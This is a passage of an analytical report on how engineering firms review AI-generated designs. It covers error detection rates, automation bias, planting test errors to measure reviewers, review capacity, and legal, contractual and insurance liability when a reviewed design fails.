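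A better AI system doesn't guarantee better drawings. Suppose an update halves the error share to 2 per cent, but the remaining errors are subtler and reviewers find only 20 per cent of them. The firm still issues 16 errors (20 × 0.8). Its override rate falls from 2.4 to 0.4 per cent, which its managers will probably take as good news.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a second engineer reviews the same 1,000 outputs and finds 60 per cent of the 16 errors the first engineer missed, 6.4 remain on average. But the missed errors are usually harder to find than the ones the first engineer caught. For example, if both engineers work from the same brief and it doesn't mention that the client plans to fill the office with files, neither will find out. If the second engineer finds only 20 per cent of the 16 errors, 12.8 remain.

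At 45 minutes a review, the second round takes 750 hours. That is 78 hours for each extra error found in the first case and 234 hours in the second. A second review may still be worth doing for a water tank that could collapse, but the firm would find more errors in the same time if the second review were different from the first.

Hospitals have long double-checked drugs when giving them. Human Reliability, a consultancy, cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double checking led to fewer medication errors than single checking. One likely reason is that the first checker often tells the second what she found, and the second then tends to confirm it. An engineering firm can avoid this by giving the second engineer the brief and the AI's output but not her colleague's notes, and by asking her to use a different method.

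### Experiments on design checking

Structural engineers were studying error detection rates decades before AI could design a beam. *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking* tested practising engineers on a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several planted errors. It examined how detection varied with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. Existing mathematical models of checking were too simple to fit the results. A single detection rate, such as 60 per cent, is therefore only an average over very different kinds of error.

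Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, distinguished three kinds of check: self-checking, a detailed check by somebody else, and a quick overview. They surveyed practising engineers for the last two, but for self-checking they used undergraduates reviewing their own exam answers, who are a poor substitute for licensed engineers. They called their data limited and their results preliminary.

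Because there was so little data, researchers turned to simulation. In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) had a computer design the same concrete beam repeatedly, making random mistakes at roughly the rates that people make them. The rate for a one-step calculation, about 1.3 per cent, came from a survey of engineering students. Whenever a result fell outside reasonable limits, the simulated designer redid the earlier steps.

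| Kind of error | Average per design, before self-correction | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step calculation | 0.078 | 0.006 | 93% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 0.050 | 0.035 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a ranked table | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1% |
| All kinds | 0.285 | 0.076 | 73% |

A slip in a long calculation often gives an absurd answer that the designer notices, such as a beam ten times too deep, but a value from the wrong row of a table looks ordinary. Stewart's simulated designer accepted any beam depth within 50 per cent of the correct one. A reviewer with the same tolerance for bending moments would have passed the floor beam designed for 200 kilonewton-metres, 31 per cent below the correct 288.

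AI's mistakes seem to be shifting towards ones that look ordinary. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to reproduce and extend physics research, compared 209 pairs of answers produced with and without computing tools. The tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. An experienced engineer's sense of whether a number looks right will therefore probably catch a smaller share of AI errors than it caught of the mistakes made by her graduate engineers.

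A reviewer's feel for numbers catches many of the errors that make buildings collapse. de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete office frame. With no checks, 78 per cent of the designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85 per cent, and a check by a superior raised it to 89 per cent. The superior therefore corrected only about 4 in every 15 of the faulty designs that remained, but these included almost all of those with very little steel, and the estimated chance of failure for an experienced designer's frame fell from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000.

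Review can therefore make a design much safer even when it catches few errors, provided that reviewers find the worst ones. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error rates are partly subjective and that only comparisons between their cases are meaningful. In a similar simulation of a steel rafter, *Error control in member design* found that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by human error. Two checks may be less effective in practice than in a simulation if the colleagues doing them trained under the same mentor.

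Two other experiments suggest how to make a check more effective. In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey put a known mistake into a model that engineers were using to explore design options. The complexity of the changes between trials affected how well the engineers could judge the model, which is a reason to vary one input at a time, as in the sensitivity test for the floor beam. Fosshage, at Sandia National Laboratories, studied observers who watched for mistakes in a simple assembly task. A job aid had only a limited effect. The more useful finding was that the chance of detection differed by type of error.

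### Automation bias and Green's argument

In most of these studies, people checked work done by other people or by a computer imitating people. When the work comes from an automated system, automation bias can lower the detection rate further, through errors of omission or commission. An engineer commits an error of omission if she leaves a failing main in the ground because the model did not flag it. She commits an error of commission if she follows the system's advice against the evidence, for instance by accepting a figure of 200 kilonewton-metres that conflicts with the design code open on her desk.

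Researchers have known about automation bias and complacency since at least the 1990s. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green draws on their work and many later studies to argue against human review requirements in general.

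Green examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that a person will catch the algorithm's mistakes. According to Green, most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk-scoring tools, but often to detain people whom the tool would have released. Explanations can also increase people's trust in an algorithm's wrong recommendations.

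For a regulator, Green's most important point is that a review requirement makes it easier to adopt a bad system if review doesn't work but everyone believes that it does. An agency that could not defend the algorithm on its own merits can point to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green concludes that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs a great many overrides.

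There are three common replies, and Green discusses all of them:

- **Better interfaces.** Software can make the reviewer enter her own preliminary answer before it displays the AI's. Some experiments found that this improves decisions. The engineer who wrote down 270 to 310 kilonewton-metres before opening the beam calculation was doing the same thing on paper.
- **Training.** This reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it.
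- **Testing people and AI together.** An agency can measure how well its staff do with the system before it goes into use, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners.

Green thinks the first two will help somewhat but doubts they can fix the problem, since organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms the people who will have to supervise it. He makes the third a condition, so the agency should not rely on human oversight unless tests show that people can oversee the system. He also wants the agency to publish its case for the system and submit it for democratic approval.

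Green's argument is weaker for some engineering decisions than for the ones he studied. An engineer can check a bending moment herself in five minutes, whereas a judge making a decision has no way to check whether the defendant will reoffend. There are also exceptions in government. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

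The 10,000 pipe scores are much more like a judge's risk scores than like a beam, because nobody can check them by eye. A utility that would reject a model for missing half of its failing mains should still reject it if the supplier promises that an engineer will review every score. Even with a beam, an engineer who can check the answer may still miss an error. The April version of California's SB 1011 addressed who reviewers are and how much time they have, but it did not require anyone to show that they found errors.

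### Rejecting a correct answer

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting a correct output. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers at first thought it had got several others wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The AI's answer was correct in each of these cases.

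Other physics benchmarks have had the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which a grader had rejected the AI's answer. It traced 86 of the rejections to faults in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the same benchmark and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

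Designing a floor beam is far more routine than solving these problems, so engineers probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the physicists were writing answer keys, which people normally prepare with some care, and an engineer's quick hand calculation gets much less.

False rejections matter more as AI improves. Suppose reviewers find 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct outputs:

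| | 40 errors in 1,000 outputs | 5 errors in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers find | 24 | 3 |
| Correct outputs that they reject | 48 | 50 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 67% | 94% |
| New errors, if 1 in 10 of the mistaken rejections spoils a sound design | 5 | 5 |
| Errors left after review | 21 | 7 |

Review nearly halves the number of errors in the left column but raises it from 5 to 7 in the right column. The 1 in 10 figure is a guess, and a firm's own figure could be much lower. But once an AI system is accurate enough, careless corrections can do more harm than the system's mistakes.

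A firm should treat an engineer's rejection of an AI's answer as a disagreement to be settled. Before changing anything, the engineer should find the step where the two calculations first differ. If she can't find it, she should ask a colleague to do the calculation by a third method without seeing either answer. The firm should also record who turned out to be right, so it can see whether its reviewers are improving the work.

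### Planting errors safely

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to put known errors in front of reviewers and count how many they find. An engineer can't seal a drawing that her firm knows to be wrong, so the firm has to make sure that no planted error ever leaves the office:

1. A test manager who reviews none of the work copies a real AI output and puts one error into the copy. The original stays untouched in the project file.
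2. She enters the error and the file number in a register that reviewers can't open. She also locks the copy so that nobody can issue it, in a way that shows only when someone tries.
3. The copy goes into a reviewer's normal queue.
4. As soon as the reviewer has made her decision, the manager tells her about the error, withdraws the copy and gives her the original to review.
5. Before the project issues anything, another person checks the register against the files and confirms that every planted copy has gone.

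The manager also has to be reachable during a test, since a reviewer who finds a planted error may call the contractor about it. For control systems, the firm should plant errors only in a simulator or in recorded data, never in running equipment.

Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. The firm should also keep the planted errors rare. If a fifth of the files contained one, reviewers would be on the alert, and the result would be a poor measure of how well they catch errors in routine work. Forty planted errors among 1,200 reviews is a rate of 1 in 30, and takes about 30 hours of reviewers' time.

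Errors that the AI has actually made are good ones to plant, and the firm can find them among the outputs it has rejected. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2021) is another source, with 145 pieces of information from interviews with 35 structural engineers. The manager should also include a few unusual but correct designs to see how often reviewers reject them.

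Suppose the firm plants 40 errors and its engineers find 24:

| Planted error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong load factor or code edition | 10 | 7 |
| Missing check, such as shear | 10 | 5 |
| Brief that no longer matches the client's plans | 10 | 3 |

The overall detection rate is 60 per cent, with a Wilson interval from about 45 to 74 per cent. If 1,000 outputs contained 40 real errors, reviewers would miss between 11 and 22 of them. The breakdown by type is more useful. If a tenth of the AI's real errors are arithmetic slips, a fifth are wrong factors or codes, 30 per cent are missing checks and 40 per cent are outdated briefs, reviewers would catch 50 per cent of them (0.09 + 0.14 + 0.15 + 0.12) and miss 20. About 11 of those 20 would be outdated briefs, so the firm would gain most by having somebody telephone the client to check that the brief is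 current.

These numbers are too small to judge individuals. An engineer who finds 3 of 5 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent. Ranking engineers on such results would be unfair and would encourage them to reject anything doubtful.

A firm can only plant the kinds of errors that somebody has thought of. To learn about other kinds, it can have two engineers separately review the same 200 real outputs. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first engineer found 12 of the second one's 18, so her detection rate is about 67 per cent. Her 20 errors are therefore about 67 per cent of the total, which makes the total about 30 (20 × 18 ÷ 12). Together they found 26, so both missed about 4. If the two engineers tend to miss the same errors, the true numbers are higher, so it is best to pair engineers with different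 training.

A licensing board or a client could ask for the results of these tests instead of the review rate. They should also ask for the list of planted errors, because a firm could report a detection rate of 90 per cent by planting only arithmetic slips, which are easy to catch.

### When output grows faster than review

At 45 minutes each, 1,200 reviews take 900 hours. If an engineer can check carefully for three hours a day, 220 days a year, she can do 660 hours of checking a year, so the firm needs about 1.4 engineers for the reviews.

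If AI doubles the firm's output to 2,400 and the firm hires nobody, each review has to fit into 22.5 minutes. Before the change there were 48 errors a year (4 per cent of 1,200), and reviewers caught 60 per cent of them, so 19 got through. Afterwards there are 96 errors, and if the hurried reviewers catch only 40 per cent, 58 get through, three times as many as before. If the engineers keep to 45 minutes and review a random half, 67 get through. Hurrying therefore lets fewer errors through than skipping half the reviews, as long as the detection rate stays above 30 per cent. But a firm that skips only low-consequence work may still be safer, even if more errors get through.

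In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target after ten months. By then, the total number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

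| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled, so nearly all the extra reviews left no evidence of a check.

Surprisingly, quality did not visibly suffer. If only the review rate had changed, and reviewers found 60 per cent of errors throughout, the share of changes with an undetected error would have risen by 27 per cent (from 0.47p to 0.59p). Instead, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the errors that people would have caught, the AI wrote better code than people had, or the lost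 human reviews had never caught much. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet.

This offers engineers only limited reassurance. A software company often learns of a fault within days and can reverse the change the same afternoon. An undersized beam may show no sign of a problem for twenty years, so failures are poor evidence of how well a firm's reviewers catch errors.

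AI reviewers may relieve some of the load, but other studies of software are discouraging. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that human maintainers had more work after their projects adopted an AI reviewer. Contributors responded by submitting more, with a surge in the first month. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI review removes the difficulties caused by volume, though its interviews suggest that overload leads teams to turn to AI reviewers. Checking the AI reviewer's comments also takes work, and 89 per cent of developers in that study reported doing it.

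Limiting what reaches the reviewers may be more effective. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 61 per cent of respondents said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem. An engineering firm can keep an AI output out of the review queue until the person who ran the AI has checked it against the brief and signed for that check.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written code changes than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it. A firm could therefore start by talking to the two or three engineers who send out the most AI work.

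He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and to decide in advance which changes can go without human review. An engineering firm can start by calculating how many decisions its reviewers have time to check. With 900 hours of checking time a year and 45 minutes per check, it can promise its clients 1,200 reviewed decisions a year. To promise 2,400, it needs another 900 hours, or a check that takes half as long and finds as many planted errors as the current one.

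## Who answers when a reviewed decision is wrong

Some errors get through even a well-staffed review. Suppose the engineer who received the clinic's foundation design overnight spends two hours checking it, misses the soft clay in the sixth borehole, and seals the drawings. Two years after the clinic opens, the corner above that clay has sunk 70 millimetres. Walls have cracked and a fire door no longer closes. Strengthening the foundation and renting temporary rooms costs the owner $1.4 million.

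The licensing board can discipline the engineer. The owner can sue her and her firm, and the firm can try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the AI agent. Her record of the review matters each time, but for different reasons:

| Route | The question | What the review record can show | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | Did she practise competently and seal properly? | Which checks she made, and how far she directed the design | Make the seal proper if she was not in responsible charge |
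| Negligence claim | Did she take less care than a prudent engineer would, and did that cause the damage? | The care she took | Excuse leaving out a check that a prudent engineer would have made |
| Owner's contract with the firm | Did the firm deliver what it promised? | Reasonable care, if that is all the firm promised | Make up for a promised result that the firm did not deliver |
| Firm's contract with the vendor | Did the vendor break its own terms? | What the agent produced, and which version produced it | Override a disclaimer |

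### What a licensing board examines

A licensing board can act before any cracks appear. Anyone who noticed the clay in the borehole log could complain to it the week after the engineer sealed the drawings.

In Newfoundland and Labrador, complaints go to a committee that decides whether there is enough evidence of conduct deserving a sanction. If the engineer used AI, PEGNL has the committee consider where the data came from or, for a commercial tool, how she vetted the vendor. It also considers what she did to verify the output, how she oversaw the work, and how openly she reported AI's role. The evidence should be proportionate to the type of tool.

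Suppose an engineer's record shows that she compared the column loads with the architect's drawings and recalculated all 24 footings, but has no entry for comparing the borehole logs with the soil the AI agent assumed. The record then shows a disciplinary committee exactly what she left out. She is still better off than with no record, because the committee may well treat one missed check less severely than approving the package unread.

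She could not blame the agent. PEGNL's guideline rules out software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings because an engineer has to understand the assumptions and judgments in a program before relying on it. But she is not guilty of every error the software makes; if she were, the committee would have no reason to ask how she verified the output. She may argue that she checked the design as a prudent engineer would, and that such a check would not have revealed the clay. A good review supports that argument, but it does not make anyone else responsible for the foundation. Here the argument fails because the clay was recorded in a log she had been given.

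### Discipline and court decisions so far

As of early December 2026, no engineering board appears to have published a disciplinary order over an engineer's use of AI, and no court appears to have decided whether an engineer was negligent in relying on it. (Case 24-2, from NSPE's ethics board, is advisory and disciplined nobody.)

Boards could probably discipline the clinic engineer under rules they already apply. In January 2026 the US Virgin Islands board suspended two engineers' licences for six months because a seal was used on land surveys that the licence holder had neither reviewed nor supervised (Gilbert, 2026, *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*). The allegations in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision of the Discipline Committee on Conduct* (2025) included failing to investigate an existing structure before designing upgrades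 to it, and leaving the design criteria and assumptions out of the calculations. Neither case concerned AI, but an engineer who seals an agent's work too quickly could easily do the same things.

Lawyers have already been disciplined for AI errors. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded a patent attorney in August 2026 for filing a chart with citations that AI had invented. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months after he submitted a brief with AI hallucinations and made false statements to a court about his use of AI. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation and can do it in minutes, but nobody is looking for the mistake in a buried footing, and a sealed drawing doesn't show that AI produced it. The lack of disciplinary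 orders against engineers is therefore weak evidence that they are using AI well.

The closest court case involving an engineering firm is *Laake v. 3M*, a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion that killed three people. 3M hired a director at KnightHawk Engineering as an expert witness to give an opinion on its technicians' safety checks. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that he asked ChatGPT in one prompt to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of his report. His lawyer said he had used it for drafting and formatting after reviewing thousands of pages himself, and had not delegated his opinions to it.

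That defence has worked elsewhere. A federal court in New York let a design expert testify about a broken axe although he had asked ChatGPT how to fasten a hammer head to its handle. He had already finished his report, so the court saw little risk that ChatGPT had affected his judgment (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025, *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*). NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes how a court in Tacoma, by contrast, excluded an expert's report because it contained invented citations. The court then dismissed the plaintiff's claims because she had too little evidence left.

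Tribunals outside the United States have reasoned in a similar way. According to Madden (2025), in *NDIS*, an Australian tribunal did not object to practitioners using AI to write up assessments they had made personally, provided they answered for the content. In British Columbia, a couple who blamed their neighbours' vegetable plants for an infestation submitted several AI-generated opinions. Mondaq's *Expert Reports Generated By Artificial Intelligence Are Prone To Being Ignored* reports that the tribunal gave the opinions no weight because expert evidence must come from a known person with known qualifications.

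These decisions are about evidence rather than design, so they do not bind a court judging the clinic's foundation. But they suggest that a judge will want to know whether the professional formed her own view before she saw the AI's. An engineer who wrote down her view of the ground the evening before could prove that she did.

### What the owner would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, the clinic's owner has to show that the engineer took less care than a reasonably prudent engineer would have, and that this caused the damage. The standard is the same whatever tool produced the drawing, as The Legal 500 explains for architects. Another engineer would probably testify that anyone designing footings reads all six logs, and the owner would probably win.

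A board can discipline an engineer even when the negligence claim against her may fail. If the soft clay lay between boreholes spaced as closely as is usual for such a site, and the engineer did everything well, the claim should fail because a prudent engineer would have missed the clay too. If she instead sealed the package without opening it, the owner would still struggle to show that her carelessness caused the damage, since a careful engineer would also have missed the clay. The board could nevertheless discipline her for sealing work she had not supervised.

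A lawyer questioning the engineer under oath would ask what method the firm uses to check AI output, who applied it, and what evidence shows that the check took place. A written method helps her if she followed it. If the firm's procedure required her to compare every borehole log with the soil profile and she didn't, the owner's lawyer will cite that requirement against her.

Tests with planted errors carry the same risk. If a firm knew from its tests that reviewers missed 70 per cent of outdated briefs and changed nothing, the results would be damaging in court. The firm should still run the tests, but it should decide beforehand who will act on the results and ask its lawyer how to keep them.

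### The firm's own duties

The owner will probably sue the firm as well as the engineer, because the firm signed the contract, is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and usually has more money.

A firm can be liable under its contract for a mistake made entirely by somebody else. The architecture firm HKS hired a structural engineering company for a hospital expansion in Florida, and the drawings left out the top layer of reinforcement in a concrete slab. Both companies missed the omission again when they approved the contractor's shop drawings. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered HKS to pay about $3.3 million for this and other defects, according to The National Law Review's *HKS Architects Liable for Defective Structural Designs on Hospital Project*. HKS had promised the owner a structural design and was still bound by that promise after hiring another company to produce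 it. A firm that gives the work to an AI agent should expect to be liable in the same way.

Clients can also want refunds when nobody has been hurt. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 government report that cited nonexistent research papers, although Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings.

PEGNL requires firms to have an AI policy, give engineers the resources and training to understand the tools, make sure engineers follow the guideline, and deal with those who don't. If the firm allowed two hours for checking the clinic's foundation when the work needed two days, a complaint could name the firm as well as the engineer.

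The ACEC Research Institute's August 2026 study goes furthest in treating AI errors as a problem of how firms are run. Its interviewees worried less about hallucinations than about whether firms have the people and procedures to catch them. Several said managers underestimate how much their staff already use AI. AI also makes it easier for staff to build their own tools and agents for projects, which many firms have little experience of managing once people rely on them. One public infrastructure owner thought the greatest long-term risk was that professionals would lose the expertise to recognise an inaccurate answer, because young engineers have traditionally gained it from the routine work that AI is taking over.

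These warnings are plausible, but the study is weak evidence of how common or serious the problems are. The institute chose its 21 interviewees for their experience with AI, and some of them sell AI products or advice. It attributes most views to "several" or "many" participants, without giving numbers, and it did not examine any errors, claims or project files. Some of the agreement among the six groups of interviewees, which the report emphasises, probably arose because the researchers built the interviews on a list of AI risks they had already drawn up from published literature. The researchers also disclosed that they used AI to help analyse the results and draft the report. A firm can use the study as a list of things to check, but not to estimate its chance of being sued.

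### What the vendor's contract leaves to the firm

HKS is now pursuing the engineering company that made the mistake. The clinic's engineers probably can't do the same with an AI vendor. Kassabian and Lim expected AI vendors to disclaim all liability for their products' output in click-through terms and leave users to verify it.

Even a vendor that accepts some liability may limit it to the fees the customer has paid. If the firm pays $3,000 a year for the agent and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $3,000 of the $1.4 million. The firm's record of the review helps only if the vendor broke a specific promise, for example by replacing the model without notice when the contract required 30 days' warning.

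The clinic's owner never accepted the vendor's terms, so those terms may not stop the owner from suing the vendor directly. But the vendor would point out that a licensed engineer reviewed and sealed the design.

The firm can therefore be liable to its client for the full loss and recover almost nothing from the vendor. PEGNL advises engineers to settle liability for AI-influenced work in their contracts. According to the ACEC study, some infrastructure owners are adding their own AI clauses on matters such as approval, disclosure and confidentiality. A small firm is unlikely to change a large vendor's terms, but it can read them before quoting a fee and refuse to promise its client that the AI's work will be free of errors.

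### What insurers ask and exclude

Professional liability insurance pays for negligence claims against the firm, up to a limit. According to The Legal 500, insurers are now examining how design firms use AI and may ask a firm to explain how it checks AI-assisted work and to show evidence. The Legal 500 also advises firms to review their policies with a broker for exclusions that affect AI-assisted work. A good checking procedure can help a firm obtain insurance, but the wording of the policy determines whether the insurer pays.

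Small differences in the wording of an exclusion could decide the clinic claim. If the policy excludes any claim arising from the use of AI, the firm may have to pay the $1.4 million itself, however well its engineer checked the design. If it excludes only AI output that no licensed engineer reviewed, the insurer could have to pay because of her record of the review. The first wording is also hard for firms to work under, because AI is in so many ordinary products that an insurer could look for it in almost any project.

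Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the firm did the work. An exclusion that a firm accepts at its 2028 renewal could therefore remove cover for a foundation it designed in 2026. A broker should ask whether a new exclusion applies to past projects.

A firm should also be careful how it describes its reviews. If it tells its insurer that a licensed engineer checks every AI output, and an audit later finds evidence for only 67.5 per cent, the insurer may dispute a claim on the ground that the firm misled it. It is safer to report the audited figure. The firm should be equally careful in its contracts, because many policies do not cover promises beyond ordinary professional care. A firm that promises a client flawless AI work may therefore have to pay for any breach itself.

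### How the standard of care may change

The standard of care depends on what competent engineers do, so it changes as their habits do. It already counts against engineers who don't check AI output. Regulators from Texas to Newfoundland have told engineers to check it, and one who hadn't would have trouble finding a respected colleague to defend her.

Not using AI may eventually count against engineers. A couple of the ACEC study's participants saw litigation over AI-assisted work beginning to change, and the study expects future questions to include why an engineer did not use an AI-assisted review. Lawyers would have a precedent for raising that question. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the US coast because their radios did not work and they missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 the judge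 Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Hand later suggested a test: a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a firm issues 1,000 designs a year, and 16 still contain an error after human review. Checking every design with AI costs $50,000 a year, plus $15,000 of engineers' time spent on false alarms, and finds 4 of the 16 errors. If 1 in 20 undetected errors eventually causes $1.4 million of damage, the check prevents an average of $280,000 of damage a year (4 × 0.05 × $1.4 million). That is more than its $65,000 cost, so under Hand's test the firm should use it.

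Courts rarely do this arithmetic. They usually judge professionals by what their colleagues ordinarily do, as does California's definition of negligence for engineers. An engineer who works without AI will therefore probably not be found negligent for that until most of her competent colleagues use it.

Engineers are likely to be expected to use AI for checking before they are expected to use it for design. An engineer who runs an AI check after her own loses nothing and can still explain every decision. Kassabian and Lim point out that people get tired and distracted, and that AI could be better at checking large volumes of output against fixed rules. Once such a check costs a few dollars and would have flagged the sixth borehole, saying "I read it carefully" will be a weaker defence than it is now.

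### Blame for errors a reviewer could not prevent

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility for an automated system's failure often falls on the person nearest to it, even if that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confused crew to fly the plane.

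Engineering firms could easily create such a position. Managers at the firm that makes 1,200 reviews a year can predict that about 19 errors will get through, but not which designs will contain them. When one of those designs fails, investigators will find the engineer who approved it and, knowing what went wrong, will point to the line she should have noticed. They will find it harder to tell from the file which managers set her workload.

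The usual reply is that a licensed engineer, unlike a pilot with seconds to react, can refuse to seal the work. Rules such as the one reprinted in NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025) require her to refuse if she was not in responsible charge of it. If the firm gives her two hours for a two-day check, she can leave the drawings unsealed, and nobody can lawfully build from them where the law requires a seal. If she seals them anyway, she accepts the risk.

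Refusing to seal the work is a good response to a bad schedule, but it doesn't help with an error the engineer has no way of seeing. Negligence law should protect her in that case, provided the court doesn't judge her in hindsight, but the injured person may then get no compensation from anyone. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm others. If it isn't, legislators could make vendors or firms pay without proof of fault, which would be fairer than expanding the reviewer's duty to cover every error.

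The reply also assumes that she is in a position to refuse. A partner who owns the firm usually is, but an engineer two years into her licence may feel that she isn't when 12 designs are due on Friday and her manager has promised them to the client. There is little direct evidence of how often employers press engineers to seal AI-assisted work. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2026) surveyed 2,368 members and licence candidates in October 2025, and 55 per cent of those in the public sector had seen recommended maintenance neglected in favour of another project. This shows that employers quite often set engineers' advice aside, sometimes for legitimate budget reasons, but not that they force anyone to seal work.

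An employer can also bypass the reviewing engineer. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Toronto firm fined $5,000 for unauthorized use of professional engineer's seal* (2026) describes a firm that put a copy of an engineer's seal on a report without the engineer's knowledge and sent it to the city of Hamilton. A court fined the firm, and its two directors pleaded guilty. Engineers should keep their digital seals where neither a manager nor an AI agent can apply them.

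An engineer in an exempt factory or utility may also have no seal to withhold. The reply is therefore convincing for a senior engineer at a consulting firm but much weaker for a junior one, and it hardly applies to an operator who watches a grid program.

A firm that relies on its engineers' power to refuse has to make refusing practical. It can let them send a refusal to a partner who has no stake in the project's deadline, record each refusal with its reason, and keep refusals out of performance reviews. If nobody refuses anything in a year of 1,200 reviews, the partners should find out why. A board investigating the clinic should ask for the firm's schedule as well as the engineer's notes, because whoever decided on two hours contributed to the mistake.

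### Licensing the people who build the AI

Responsibility can also be shared with the people who make the system. NSPE proposes that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system that directly affects public safety meet the same standards as a licensed engineer.

The argument for licensing AI developers is that they make engineering decisions. Whoever trained the clinic's agent influenced how it treats one odd borehole among six, and will influence thousands of other foundation designs the same way. An engineer who sealed one of those designs could lose her licence, a penalty that doesn't apply to an unlicensed developer. A licensed developer would also have a personal duty to the public that she could cite if her employer wanted to release a tool too early.

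One objection is that it is hard to say whom the rule would cover, since thousands of people work on a general-purpose language model and most have no idea that somebody will use it to size footings. The usual route to a licence would also test the wrong skills, because an engineering degree and four years of practice do not teach anyone to evaluate a language model. The US licensing boards' national council introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in its first five sittings. State boards would have no practical authority over developers abroad, including those in China who release models that anyone can download. In many states, the industrial exemptions would excuse in-house developers unless legislators repealed them, as NSPE wants.

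These objections are strong against licensing everyone who builds a general model, but much weaker against licensing the people who adapt one to a specific job that affects safety or approve its use there. An engineer who configures an agent to design foundations, or installs a model that controls a dam gate, knows what it is for and can test it on that task. These people are few enough for a board to supervise. Alberta's regulator already expects its licensed engineers to authenticate and validate the AI systems they develop. A legislature could start by requiring one named, licensed engineer to approve each AI system before it controls public infrastructure and again after every major update.
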